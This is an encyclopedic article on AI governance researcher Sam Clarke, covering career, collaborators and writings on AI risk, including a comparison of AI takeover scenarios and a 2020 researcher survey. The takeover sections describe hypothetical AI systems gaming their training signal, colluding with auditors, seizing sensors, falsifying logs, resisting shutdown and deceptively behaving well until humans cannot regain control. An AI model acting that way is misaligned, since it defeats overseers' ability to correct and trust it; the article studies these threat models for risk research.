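# Sam Clarke: Career and Writings on AI Risk and Governance

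## Education, posts held and collaborators

Sam Clarke is a researcher who worked in Cambridge and then in Oxford. Between 2020 and 2023, Clarke wrote about how advanced artificial intelligence might lead to catastrophe and what the field of AI governance should do about it. The output consists of a conference paper and a handbook chapter, both with Jess Whittlestone, and a dozen or so longer posts on the internet forums where much of the AI safety field debates its ideas. In much of this work, Clarke sorts and compares other people's scenarios or measures how many researchers believe them.

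### Basic ideas

An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Some of the outcomes that worried Clarke would leave people alive but could still qualify, such as a totalitarian regime that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would probably not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) counted that kind of event as a global catastrophe, and treated extinction and the locking-in of bad institutions separately.

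*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what people want. Researchers commonly divide it by where the fault arises. In *outer misalignment*, the training objective does not reward the behaviour people want. In *inner misalignment*, the system acquires a goal that differs from the training objective and keeps pursuing that goal competently in situations it did not meet in training.

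Clarke had doubts about how well anyone had argued for inner misalignment. On the AI Alignment Forum, a site for discussing technical alignment research, Clarke asked for short statements of the strongest arguments that alignment will fail, and then posted an answer. The case for outer misalignment, which Clarke took from Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, is that nobody can define obedience, consent or helpfulness precisely enough to train on them, so developers have to use stand-ins. On this argument, some undesirable behaviour will score very well on any stand-in, and training will then reinforce it. Much simpler systems with much simpler objectives had already gone wrong in this way.

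For inner misalignment, Clarke listed the argument that influence helps with almost any goal, so training may reward a system for gaining influence until the system values it for its own sake. A system might also learn rules of thumb that work in training but fail elsewhere. Clarke was less impressed by an analogy with evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly aim at other things. Clarke called the naive version of this argument "quite weak" and wanted more work on how closely machine learning resembles evolution. Clarke was equally unimpressed by the claim that the intended goal is a tiny target among all the goals compatible with good training scores, noting that people often hit narrow and improbable targets. Clarke still thought inner misalignment might be a big problem, but had not seen a good argument that it was the main one.

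Clarke and co-author Sammy Martin used *AI takeover* to mean a situation in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions about the future. In a comment on a post about AI tools for mass persuasion, Clarke questioned whether "takeover" was the right word for the tools' effects. Such tools might harden ideologies, make coordination more difficult or concentrate power in a few people, all of which could raise existential risk. But Clarke could see no case for a takeover by systems without goals, since they would have no motive for one. Clarke did think someone might make a case for takeover by systems with goals but only narrow abilities.

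*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term covers any AI with that effect, whether it is one system or many, and whether or not it thinks at all like people do. Estimates of when such AI will arrive are called *AI timelines*.

*AI governance* covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of improving them. The second part comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *AI Governance* (2022), he used the term to include policy and research efforts to make AI go well, and argued that the field should set its scope ambitiously wide. In their handbook chapter, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone put more emphasis on the practical aim of reducing the risk of harm while letting society have the benefits. This requires predicting a very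 uncertain future and deciding what would count as a benefit.

### Career

The fullest public account of Clarke's career is a three-sentence profile on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The profile lists Clarke's background as computer science and philosophy. No public source names a degree or university.

Clarke's first work in the field came out of two programmes for new researchers, AI Safety Camp and the summer research fellowship of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research institute at the University of Oxford. At the fourth AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects, Clarke worked with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett on a survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which they sent out in August 2020. The fellowship contributed to *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*,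 a post about an influential account of how AI might go wrong. Clarke estimated that the post took about 70 hours of focused work, most of it during the fellowship, thanked eleven people for their help, and labelled the result "My Best Guess".

Clarke then took a research post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. According to CSER, Clarke's job there was to understand the main sources of risk from advanced AI. The start date is not public. In January 2022 Clarke used the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, to advertise a CSER vacancy for a senior research associate on long-term AI risk and governance. The title page of the paper Clarke and Whittlestone presented at a conference in Oxford that August still lists Clarke at the Leverhulme Centre.

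Clarke then became Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford that Dafoe founded. CSER describes the work as answering high-level questions about GovAI's programmes and overall direction. The job was different from the one in Cambridge, and Clarke's writing shifted in the same direction. Clarke's last two full posts, from June 2023, are about the people and skills that AI governance needed. Clarke also posted a series of rough notes on the EA Forum about how to build up the field, including whether its established members spent enough time mentoring. In one note Clarke looks back on the first half of 2023, so it probably dates from around the middle of that year or later.

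Clarke held the Leverhulme post in Cambridge before the GovAI post in Oxford, according to CSER. The dates are less clear. If the affiliation on the conference paper was up to date, Clarke moved to GovAI no earlier than the summer of 2022. GovAI's *Team* page did not list Clarke in August 2025 or in November 2026. CSER's undated profile still describes Clarke as working at GovAI, but GovAI's own staff lists are better evidence.

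Clarke's present role is not public. The name is common, so a Sam Clarke in some other technology or policy job may well be someone else. There is no record of Clarke holding a post at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks. Its *Our Team* page of May 2024 lists Whittlestone but not Clarke.

### Collaborators

Jess Whittlestone contributed to Clarke's work from the start. In the acknowledgements to the first post, Clarke especially thanked Whittlestone for long conversations, detailed comments on drafts and advice about which ideas to pursue. The two then wrote the conference paper and the handbook chapter together. The chapter comes second, after Dafoe's overview of the field, in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues.

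Whittlestone was the more senior of the pair. TIME reports that Whittlestone studied mathematics and philosophy, took a doctorate in behavioural science and started working on AI policy in 2018. According to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* page, Whittlestone was a senior research fellow at Cambridge and deputy director of its AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, part of both the Leverhulme Centre and CSER. Whittlestone then became Head of AI Policy at CLTR. GovAI, where Whittlestone is an affiliate, now gives Whittlestone's title as Senior Adviser on AI Policy.

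Sammy Martin worked with Clarke on the comparison of takeover scenarios. Martin has a first degree in physics and philosophy from Durham and a master's in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh. In 2025 Martin joined Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and is now a Senior Researcher there on global catastrophic risks, looking for projects worth funding. Martin had earlier forecast catastrophic AI risks at the Transformative Futures Institute and studied AI conflict at the Center on Long-Term Risk (a different organisation from CLTR). The Sammy Martin who posts on the forum LessWrong is the same person, as that author's profile mentions the same two institutes and the Edinburgh degree. Martin kept writing on these questions after Clarke stopped, with posts on the difficulty of alignment in 2023 and 2024 and one on global governance strategies in December 2024.

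Alexis Carlier was part of the survey team and is also thanked in Clarke's first post. Carlier was on the founding team of GovAI and later became an AI security fellow at RAND, the American research organisation. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Carlier is now co-founder and chief executive of the company Asymmetric Security.

Jonas Schuett, the third member of the survey team, now works under the name Jonas Freund. GovAI listed Schuett as Senior Research Fellow in August 2025 and Freund in the same post in November 2026. GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page has Schuett's name in its web address. It lists a doctorate in law from Goethe University Frankfurt, a law degree from Heidelberg and a seat on the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability. The OECD's biography, *Jonas Schuett*, lists the same law degree and seat, and a Frankfurt doctorate close to completion.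 Freund leads GovAI's risk management team and advises AI companies and governments. On the EA Forum, jonasschuett also mentions advising the British government on AI regulation, an internship in DeepMind's public policy team and work as a consultant at KPMG.

Di Cooke wrote one post with Clarke, on the early regulation of electricity. In August 2025 GovAI listed Cooke as an affiliate and described Cooke as a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

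### Main writings

Clarke's EA Forum profile shows no full post after 13 June 2023. The list omits questions, job notices and most links to other people's work. In the titles, "x-risk" is short for existential risk, and "longtermist" refers to the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally.

- 2020: *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*
- 8 June 2021: *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, with Carlier and Schuett
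- 2021: *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, with Martin, who posted a link to a companion piece on how plausible the scenarios are on 27 September
- 13 October 2021: *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*
- 15 October 2021: *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*
- 18 January 2022: *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* and *The longtermist AI governance landscape*
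- June 2022: *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, with Whittlestone (preprint of the handbook chapter)
- August 2022: *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, with Whittlestone (conference paper, on the forum from 18 July)
- 8 August 2022: *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*
- 10 October 2022: *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*
- 19 December 2022: *The 'Old AI'*, with Cooke
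- 30 March 2023: *Deference on AI timelines*
- 13 June 2023: *Some talent needs in AI governance* and *Aptitudes for AI governance work*

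## How AI takeover scenarios differ

### Clarke's reading of "What failure looks like"

Clarke's first post on AI risk is about a story by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. *What failure looks like* describes two ways to lose control of AI that differ from the usual picture, in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. In part 1, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. In part 2, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

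Clarke concentrated on part 1 because it was the vaguer of the two. For example, a government that wants people to be safe might train an AI system to reduce reported crime, because safety is hard to measure and reported crime is easy. Companies and other institutions do the same with measures such as profit and life satisfaction, and they hand over more decisions to AI systems as the numbers improve. Eventually the numbers no longer reflect what people cared about, and by then people can't take back control of those decisions.

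Christiano's "What failure looks like" left it unclear why the bad situation in part 1 would become permanent, and how bad it would be. AI does not directly kill everyone in part 1, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe only if the situation is permanent. Clarke was not the only confused reader. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by another forum user, gives three objections to the idea that part 1 is likely enough to worry about.

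Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could make the situation permanent. Three of them explain why people who see the problem coming might still fail to act. One is competition. A police chief who gives up a cheap but biased prediction algorithm will probably see reported crime rise, which is bad for the chief's career. Another is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby to keep them. Clarke gave the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong. People would be better off than today for a while, and it is easier to argue from a rising number than from a vague sense that life could be better.

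These mechanisms only explain a delay, so Clarke added two that could make the change irreversible. First, society might come to depend on AI as it now depends on electricity. Once most doctors and lawyers were AIs, for example, society would probably shut most of the schools that train human ones. Second, the systems might resist being switched off, because that would lower the scores they were trained to raise. Clarke thought that narrow systems would only manage small deceptions, such as a police AI giving better protection to people who don't file complaints, but that a more general system could divide its opponents or cut off funding for research into better-aligned AI.

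Clarke used historical examples as evidence that such mechanisms can do lasting damage. Competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change until some of the harm was irreversible, although in that case the harm is permanent because of physics. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, physical strain and perhaps a poorer diet. But farmers outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations farming communities were too large, and probably too unskilled at foraging, to go back.

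Clarke's closest analogy was the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there, and by 1872 the British had a great deal of control over its future. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without them. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war.

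Clarke called this reasoning "far from decisive", which seems right, because the mechanisms prevailed in all three cases and Clarke left the search for counterexamples to future work. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, liked the New Zealand analogy but thought that dependency and resistance mattered more than the other three mechanisms. A forum critic argued that none of the five would plausibly cause an existential catastrophe unless the AI systems sought power. The critic pointed out that YouTube's recommendation algorithm started out maximising clicks, and that YouTube had already modified it to learn from human feedback. The New Zealand case somewhat supports the critic, since the Māori faced an opponent with its own aims.

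Clarke listed possible outcomes from slow extinction to a world much better than today's that still fell short of its potential. Human institutions that pursue numerical targets gave mixed evidence about how bad the outcome would be. CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime, led officers to underreport it. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers put the real fall at about 40%. The pressure on academics to publish also distorts research, but they still do much important work. In a later forum exchange, Clarke came to find extinction under part 1 somewhat less far-fetched.

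### Three variables, seven scenarios

By 2021 several other researchers had written takeover stories, and it was hard to tell which of them really disagreed. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Clarke and Martin compared seven of these stories. The median respondent in Clarke's survey of researchers assigned about half of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe to three of the seven together (brain-in-a-box and the two parts of Christiano's story).

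Clarke and Martin held that three variables are enough to tell the seven apart:

- Speed. In a fast scenario, AI capabilities jump suddenly, far beyond what past progress would lead one to expect. In a slow one, progress is incremental, though it may still be much quicker than today.
- Number of systems. A takeover is unipolar if one AI system ends up in control and multipolar if many do.
- Misalignment. The systems may be outer-misaligned, because they faithfully pursue a badly chosen training objective, or inner-misaligned, because they have picked up some other goal.

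They also listed agency and generality, but these do not vary because all seven scenarios involve broadly capable systems that make and carry out long-term plans.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box, outer version | Fast | One | Outer | One system quickly becomes too capable for anyone to stop |
| Brain-in-a-box, inner version | Fast | One | Inner | The same, with a goal that arose during training |
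| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Fast | Many | Outer | Several systems run whole industries within months and exhaust what people need to live |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Influence drains away with no clear point of no return |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems seize the sensors and feedback that people judge them by |
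| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer | Systems maximise output and use up water and oxygen |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner | Systems stop obeying during a war, disaster or cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Either | One system pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats all opposition |

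In the classic brain-in-a-box scenario, which many people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system becomes superhuman at everything in a world much like the present one. Clarke and Martin suspected that most people who worry about this scenario have the inner-misaligned version in mind. They doubted that the difference between inner and outer misalignment would matter much in practice, because either kind of system would seek influence and be able to take it. At most, people might have a better chance of bargaining with an outer-misaligned system early on, because they could understand its goal and threaten it.

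In Flash economy, companies share a breakthrough quickly enough that several systems become superintelligent within months. To avoid fighting each other, the systems divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. In the first year, people receive free housing and luxury goods. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy completely, and the systems have fortified their factories. Production Web is a slower version of this scenario, which leaves more time for regulation or better alignment techniques to prevent the takeover.

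Kokotajlo's soft takeoff begins like part 1 or part 2, with many misaligned systems at work across the economy. Then one of them buys more computing hardware, spends more on improving itself and gets so far ahead that it can beat everyone else. The ending resembles brain-in-a-box, except that AI has already transformed the world by then.

None of the seven scenarios in the table is a fast takeover by many inner-misaligned systems, although the variables don't rule one out.

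### The sensory window and the colluding factory

A more serious difficulty is that three of the scenarios share the same values on all three variables. Part 1, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (the auditor story, for short) and Production Web are all slow, multipolar and outer-misaligned. If outer misalignment were simply present or absent, the variables would not be enough to distinguish these scenarios. Clarke and Martin avoided this problem by treating outer misalignment as a matter of degree.

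To explain the degrees, they compared a training objective to a "sensory window" through which a system views the world, like a huge bank of camera feeds. The window includes human feedback and statistics such as unemployment, inflation and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make the view look good. The easiest way to do that may be to make things good if the window is wide and detailed, but faking the view is easier if it is small or blurry.

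*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes an AI-run factory that colludes with the auditors who value its output, producing an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. When people discover the fraud, they punish collusion in training and add sensors that would reveal it. The same trick no longer works, but training has only penalised fraud that people eventually recognise, so a system can also do well by planning fraud that nobody ever recognises. More capable systems find more ways to do this. Eventually, the surest way to keep the numbers high is to control the sensors and anyone who might interfere with them.

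Clarke and Martin derived several differences between the three scenarios from the width of the window. Part 1 has the widest window, so the systems would have trouble wiping people out without the deaths registering somewhere, and there is perhaps an even chance that they leave some people alone. In the auditor story, human survival is much less likely, and the systems can take over at a lower level of ability, so the point of no return comes sooner. In Production Web, the systems pursue only output and do not need to fool anyone, so the point of no return comes sooner still, and extinction is the only likely result.

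Warning shots, meaning small or medium-sized accidents that reveal the danger in time, should follow the same order. The more a window leaves out, the more harmful behaviour goes unpunished in training, and the more accidents there are. Production Web would therefore have the most warning shots and part 1 the fewest. For Production Web to happen, people would have to keep deploying the systems despite repeated accidents, so Clarke and Martin concluded that competition would have to be especially fierce.

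The three variables do separate the seven scenarios, but only if the third is a scale, and nobody has a way to measure it. Clarke and Martin ranked the three objectives by judgement. The link to warning shots is less secure than the ranking, because it depends on people deploying systems before they can foresee that an accident would get them shut down. In a comment under the post, one of the pair suggested that systems might instead be able to plan far ahead from the start. The factory and the auditor would then predict that someone would probably catch them, and wait, so there might be hardly any warning shots, however bad the objective.

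Part 2 lies beyond this scale because its systems have goals unrelated to the training objective, such as not being shut down. They behave well early on because obedience is the best way to survive and gain influence. They have no need to keep behaving well once people can no longer regain control, so Clarke and Martin expected the point of no return to come earlier than in any of the slow outer-misaligned stories. It would come earlier still if the systems had similar goals or cooperated well.

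### What each scenario has to assume

The variables describe how a takeover unfolds but not how believable it is. Martin took up that question in *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*, written with Clarke's help. Martin and Clarke (2021), in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, summarised its four characteristics:

- crucial decisions, the specific human choices that a takeover requires
- competitive pressures, the strength of the incentives to deploy AI despite its dangers
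- takeover capabilities, how powerful the systems must be to succeed
- hackability, how far short-term, case-by-case fixes are enough to keep systems aligned

Fast and slow scenarios need very different assumptions. In brain-in-a-box, a few people make one or two bad decisions, and the system's sudden leap in ability lets it take over. It starts with almost nothing, so it has to be extraordinarily capable. In a slow scenario, people have years to notice that something is wrong, so there has to be a social explanation for why so many companies and governments carry on. But the systems can be much weaker, because people have already given them factories, drones and money. In part 1, they need no special ability to seize power, because people hand it over.

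Martin gave one historical parallel to suggest that people would not carry on and another to suggest that they would. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where they might have gained from it, but the world kept industrialising after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Which parallel fits better depends partly on how long the harm takes to follow the profit, and on whether it falls on the decision-makers.

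It is just as hard to say how capable an AI system must be to take over. On an economic view, it would need a large share of the world's output or computing power before it could defeat everyone else. But in 1920 Hitler had a negligible share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he had enough power to cause the deaths of millions. If something similar is possible for AI, a system might not need to be much more intelligent than a clever person.

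Martin thought the slow scenarios were most dangerous at intermediate levels of hackability. In that case, fixes work on weaker systems, so people grow confident and hand over more decisions, and then a fix fails on a system too powerful to correct. He expected outer alignment to go this way without new techniques, because the best available approach was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges. If fixes always work, people can keep making systems safe as problems appear, and if they never work, accidents continue and people will probably slow down or stop. Hackability hardly matters in fast scenarios, because there is no time to fix anything.

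The treatment of competitive pressure is less convincing. In the first post, Clarke and Martin reasoned that it must be higher in the auditor story than in part 1, because people carry on despite worse accidents. In the follow-up, Martin rated it lower, because people in the auditor story try harder to fix each accident. The term seems to cover both the pressure to keep deploying AI and the pressure to skimp on making it safe, and one can be strong while the other is weak.

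Varying the assumptions also gave Martin new scenarios. If society has some unusual weakness, a system that is no smarter than its rivals might take over through one exceptional skill, such as manipulation. In Compounding Disasters, another scenario, early accidents do so much damage that even fairly unimpressive systems can take over. For instance, an AI adviser might mislead a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons might attack cities. This weakens the hope that warning shots will make people safer, since an accident can also destroy the trust and institutions they would need to respond.

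### Reception and later scenarios

Shah recommended both takeover posts as an overview but corrected one detail. Clarke and Martin had described Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, as an elaboration of part 2, while Shah thought it applied to all the scenarios. One of the two agreed, except about brain-in-a-box, because Carlsmith did not assume very rapid progress. Shah replied that not assuming very rapid progress is different from assuming it won't happen. Carlsmith then said the analysis was meant to cover basically all of these cases, fast or slow, with one system or many, as long as misaligned systems end up seeking power and this leads to existential catastrophe.

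Another reader objected to sorting only bad outcomes. The reader argued that flash economy is close to a world in which AI systems compete and cooperate in an ordinary economy, and that listing only disasters hides the gradual range between the two. The reader also noted that people had feared Standard Oil, IBM and others would end up owning everything, and that competition usually prevented it. The reply was that power-seeking AI systems give a specific reason to expect worse than any past monopoly, and that outcomes would mostly fall into two groups, because people either keep control of the future or lose more and more of it. That may be true of the scenarios that end in extinction, but it is harder to defend for part 1, because Clarke's own 2020 list of possible outcomes included worlds better than today's.

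Other researchers later sorted the same literature differently. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) assessed the strengths and weaknesses of several scenarios to choose research projects. They found Christiano's part 2 plausible but complained that he had not specified which systems would fail, or why governments would not keep humans in charge of military decisions. In the accompanying *Clarifying AI X-risk*, DeepMind's safety team grouped scenarios by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches terms across fourteen sources, including Clarke and Martin's post, and describes the matches as only approximate.

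The variables also apply to newer scenarios, although the placements here are not Clarke and Martin's. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over most of the research at a leading American company and capabilities leap ahead within about a year. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned system makes a deal with its Chinese rival and humanity dies out. This scenario is fast, close to unipolar and mainly inner-misaligned, like the inner version of brain-in-a-box. But AI is already widespread before the takeover, as in Kokotajlo's earlier soft takeoff.

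*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow, multipolar scenario that does not fit the third variable. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because these would no longer need human participation, even if no AI system set out to take power. Of the seven scenarios, this most resembles part 1. In a 2020 footnote to the first post, Clarke noted that part 1 might happen even if researchers found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, but left the idea for another time. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has since objected to the label "gradual disempowerment", writing in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that it conflates several scenarios, only some of which make sense.

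Christiano, who wrote three of the seven scenarios, has continued to worry about systems that learn to look good. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a range of cheating, from flattering human judges to rigging tests, falsifying logs and compromising servers. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity so that nobody can ever correct their scores. A system that is caught cheating and penalised may learn either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught. Christiano did not know which was more likely, but expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real.

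## What researchers and forum users said they believed

### The 2020 survey

A year before comparing takeover scenarios with Martin, Clarke tried to find out which scenarios researchers believed. Critics had attacked the original stories by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts, so it was no longer clear what experts found plausible. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at organisations such as FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five (56%) replied, and the results appeared in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021).

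The questionnaire had five named scenarios:

- "Superintelligence", the brain-in-a-box scenario
- part 2 of *What failure looks like* (influence-seeking systems)
- part 1 of *What failure looks like* (easily measured goals)
- war between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI
- intentional misuse of AI, outside such a war

The survey also had an option for "other scenarios". Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and estimate the chance that each scenario was the cause. These are conditional probabilities, so they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The actual chance of a scenario is its conditional probability multiplied by the overall risk. For example, someone who gives misuse 12% thinks there is a 1.2% chance of catastrophe through misuse if they put the overall risk at 10%, but a 0.12% chance if they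 put it at 1%.

Clarke and colleagues also asked about the overall risk but left those answers out of the published summary. The blogger Scott Alexander described some of them in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median was about 10%, with about 5% for the next 50 years and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The median conditional probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios", most of which had no public write-up. Respondents had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

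"Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, but 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents might have found a sudden leap in AI as believable as before, but come to think that something else would go wrong first.

### How much the respondents disagreed

The median respondent's total of 50% for the three takeover scenarios (the first three in the list) looks like a mistake, because three medians of at most 12.5% cannot add up to more than 37.5%. But medians don't add up the way averages do. Suppose there are only three respondents, who all put half of their probability on takeover but have different favourites:

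| Respondent | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 | Part 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

In this example, the three medians add up to 30%, but everyone's total is 50%. Each scenario has one high answer, which doesn't affect its median but does count towards that person's total. If the same people had given the highest answers to all three scenarios, there would be no gap. The gap in the real survey suggests that different people worried about different takeovers, and Clarke found only weak correlations between scenarios. The gap may also exist because respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the medians may come from slightly different groups.

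Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the answers and their mean. As a benchmark, they imagined six equal groups of respondents, each certain of a different option. For each option, one respondent in six answers 100% and the rest answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. Those answers are 83.3 and 16.7 points from the mean, and the average distance is (83.3 + 5 × 16.7) / 6, or about 28 points.

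The actual mean absolute deviations were between 9 and 18 points, and 13 for "Superintelligence". If people divided 100% among six options at random, with every possible split equally likely, the figure would be about 11 points, which is a less extreme benchmark than 28. The respondents presumably weren't guessing, but as a group they agreed about as little as they would have with random answers. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

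### Critics and lessons

Several respondents complained that the scenarios overlapped, even though the descriptions of part 1 and misuse explicitly excluded some of the others. The survey's definition of the catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The team had meant to include such cases but had not said so clearly, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them. Replying under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong, Schuett accepted the criticism but guessed that most participants hadn't thought of such cases and that the effect on the results was small.

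All the respondents worked on AI safety or governance, so they were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. This mainly affects the estimates of overall risk, but it could also affect the conditional answers. According to Alexander, policy people were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, and technical people about failures of alignment, with differences of roughly 10% versus 15%. Inviting a different mix of people could therefore have changed the ranking of scenarios whose medians were only 2.5 points apart. Outsiders can't check this, because the full results are unpublished and the team had promised that nobody else would see the raw answers. Clarke later found that promise frustrating because it also excluded people who could have helped with the analysis.

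In *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from October 2021, Clarke attributed much of the survey's trouble to asking for precise numbers about vague concepts. Two respondents could understand "existential catastrophe" differently, and the people adding up the answers wouldn't notice. Clarke didn't think better definitions would have solved this, because most researchers wouldn't accept any one way of dividing up the subject. About ten people had tested the questions while thinking aloud, and more than once the team made a change that one tester wanted and the next tester suggested reversing it. The team had also hoped to learn which arguments motivated researchers, but gave up on drawing clear conclusions because some respondents rejected or misunderstood the categories.

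Clarke recommended more open questions, or interviews instead of a survey. Another option was the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons before revising. Clarke also regretted not preregistering the analysis, which would have committed the team in advance to how it would interpret the data. The team had mostly hoped interesting patterns would emerge, and reviewers found flaws in the conclusions of the first write-up. This is a reason to doubt broader conclusions from the data, but not the medians. A survey specialist agreed with most of the advice but warned that open questions take a lot of effort and can make people answer the other questions carelessly or drop out.

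In March 2023 Maxime Riché, a forum user, tried to use the numbers to set priorities. Riché matched each scenario to a field of research that might prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation would be half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that anyone could draw such conclusions, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields don't match scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both war and catastrophic misalignment. Clarke thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful.

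Riché replied that uncertain estimates are worth using when there is nothing better, and that high-level comparisons take much less work. That is a fair answer to the point about uncertainty, but not to the one about fields and scenarios. The survey covered only what would have gone wrong, and even a likely cause of catastrophe may be very hard to address.

### Whose timelines?

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, from October 2022, Clarke worried that apparent agreement about timelines might not be real. People in the field often asked each other when transformative AI would arrive, but Clarke suspected that few had worked out their own answer. If five people say 2040 because they all read the same report, a listener who treats them as independent sources counts one piece of evidence five times. Clarke suggested that everyone's knowledge of timelines might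 come from the same ten or so people.

Clarke expected that giving a number without naming its source would make people overconfident and lead groups of friends to converge on the same views for no good reason. It could also hide bad choices about whom to trust. Clarke recommended naming the source along with the number, and considered "I don't know who to defer to" a perfectly good answer.

A forum user, Emrik, objected that naming sources might not be enough. Someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may think they are judging the reasons when they are just trusting the speaker, who has also chosen which arguments to pass on. Clarke admitted that he had often made this mistake. Another reader described the opposite problem, that people in the field dismiss sceptics such as Gary Marcus and perhaps become even more confident when they hear them.

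The meaning of "deference" was also unclear. One commenter distinguished adopting an expert's probability from treating the expert's opinion as evidence. For instance, someone who is 90% sure of a claim and adopts an expert's 80% becomes less confident, even though the expert thinks the claim is likely. Clarke agreed that the community used the word loosely, but wanted to reserve it for relying on others' beliefs without engaging with their arguments.

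Clarke attached a short survey to the post, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, and published the results in March 2023 as *Deference on AI timelines*. The survey asked people to name the three sources they deferred to most, and 91 forum users answered. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy known for a forecast based on comparisons with biological brains. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy were the next most common. Giving more weight to first choices hardly changed the results.

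These results partly support the argument about the ten people. A few names dominated, and Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions. But Clarke had expected fewer respondents to name themselves and less variety in the other answers. Some of the less popular sources may also have deferred to the popular ones, but the survey could not detect this.

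Anyone could take part, so the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone the people whose decisions depend on timelines. People with their own views may have been more willing to answer. Another user, jtm, added that respondents might not want to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. The line between checking an argument and trusting its author was also unclear.

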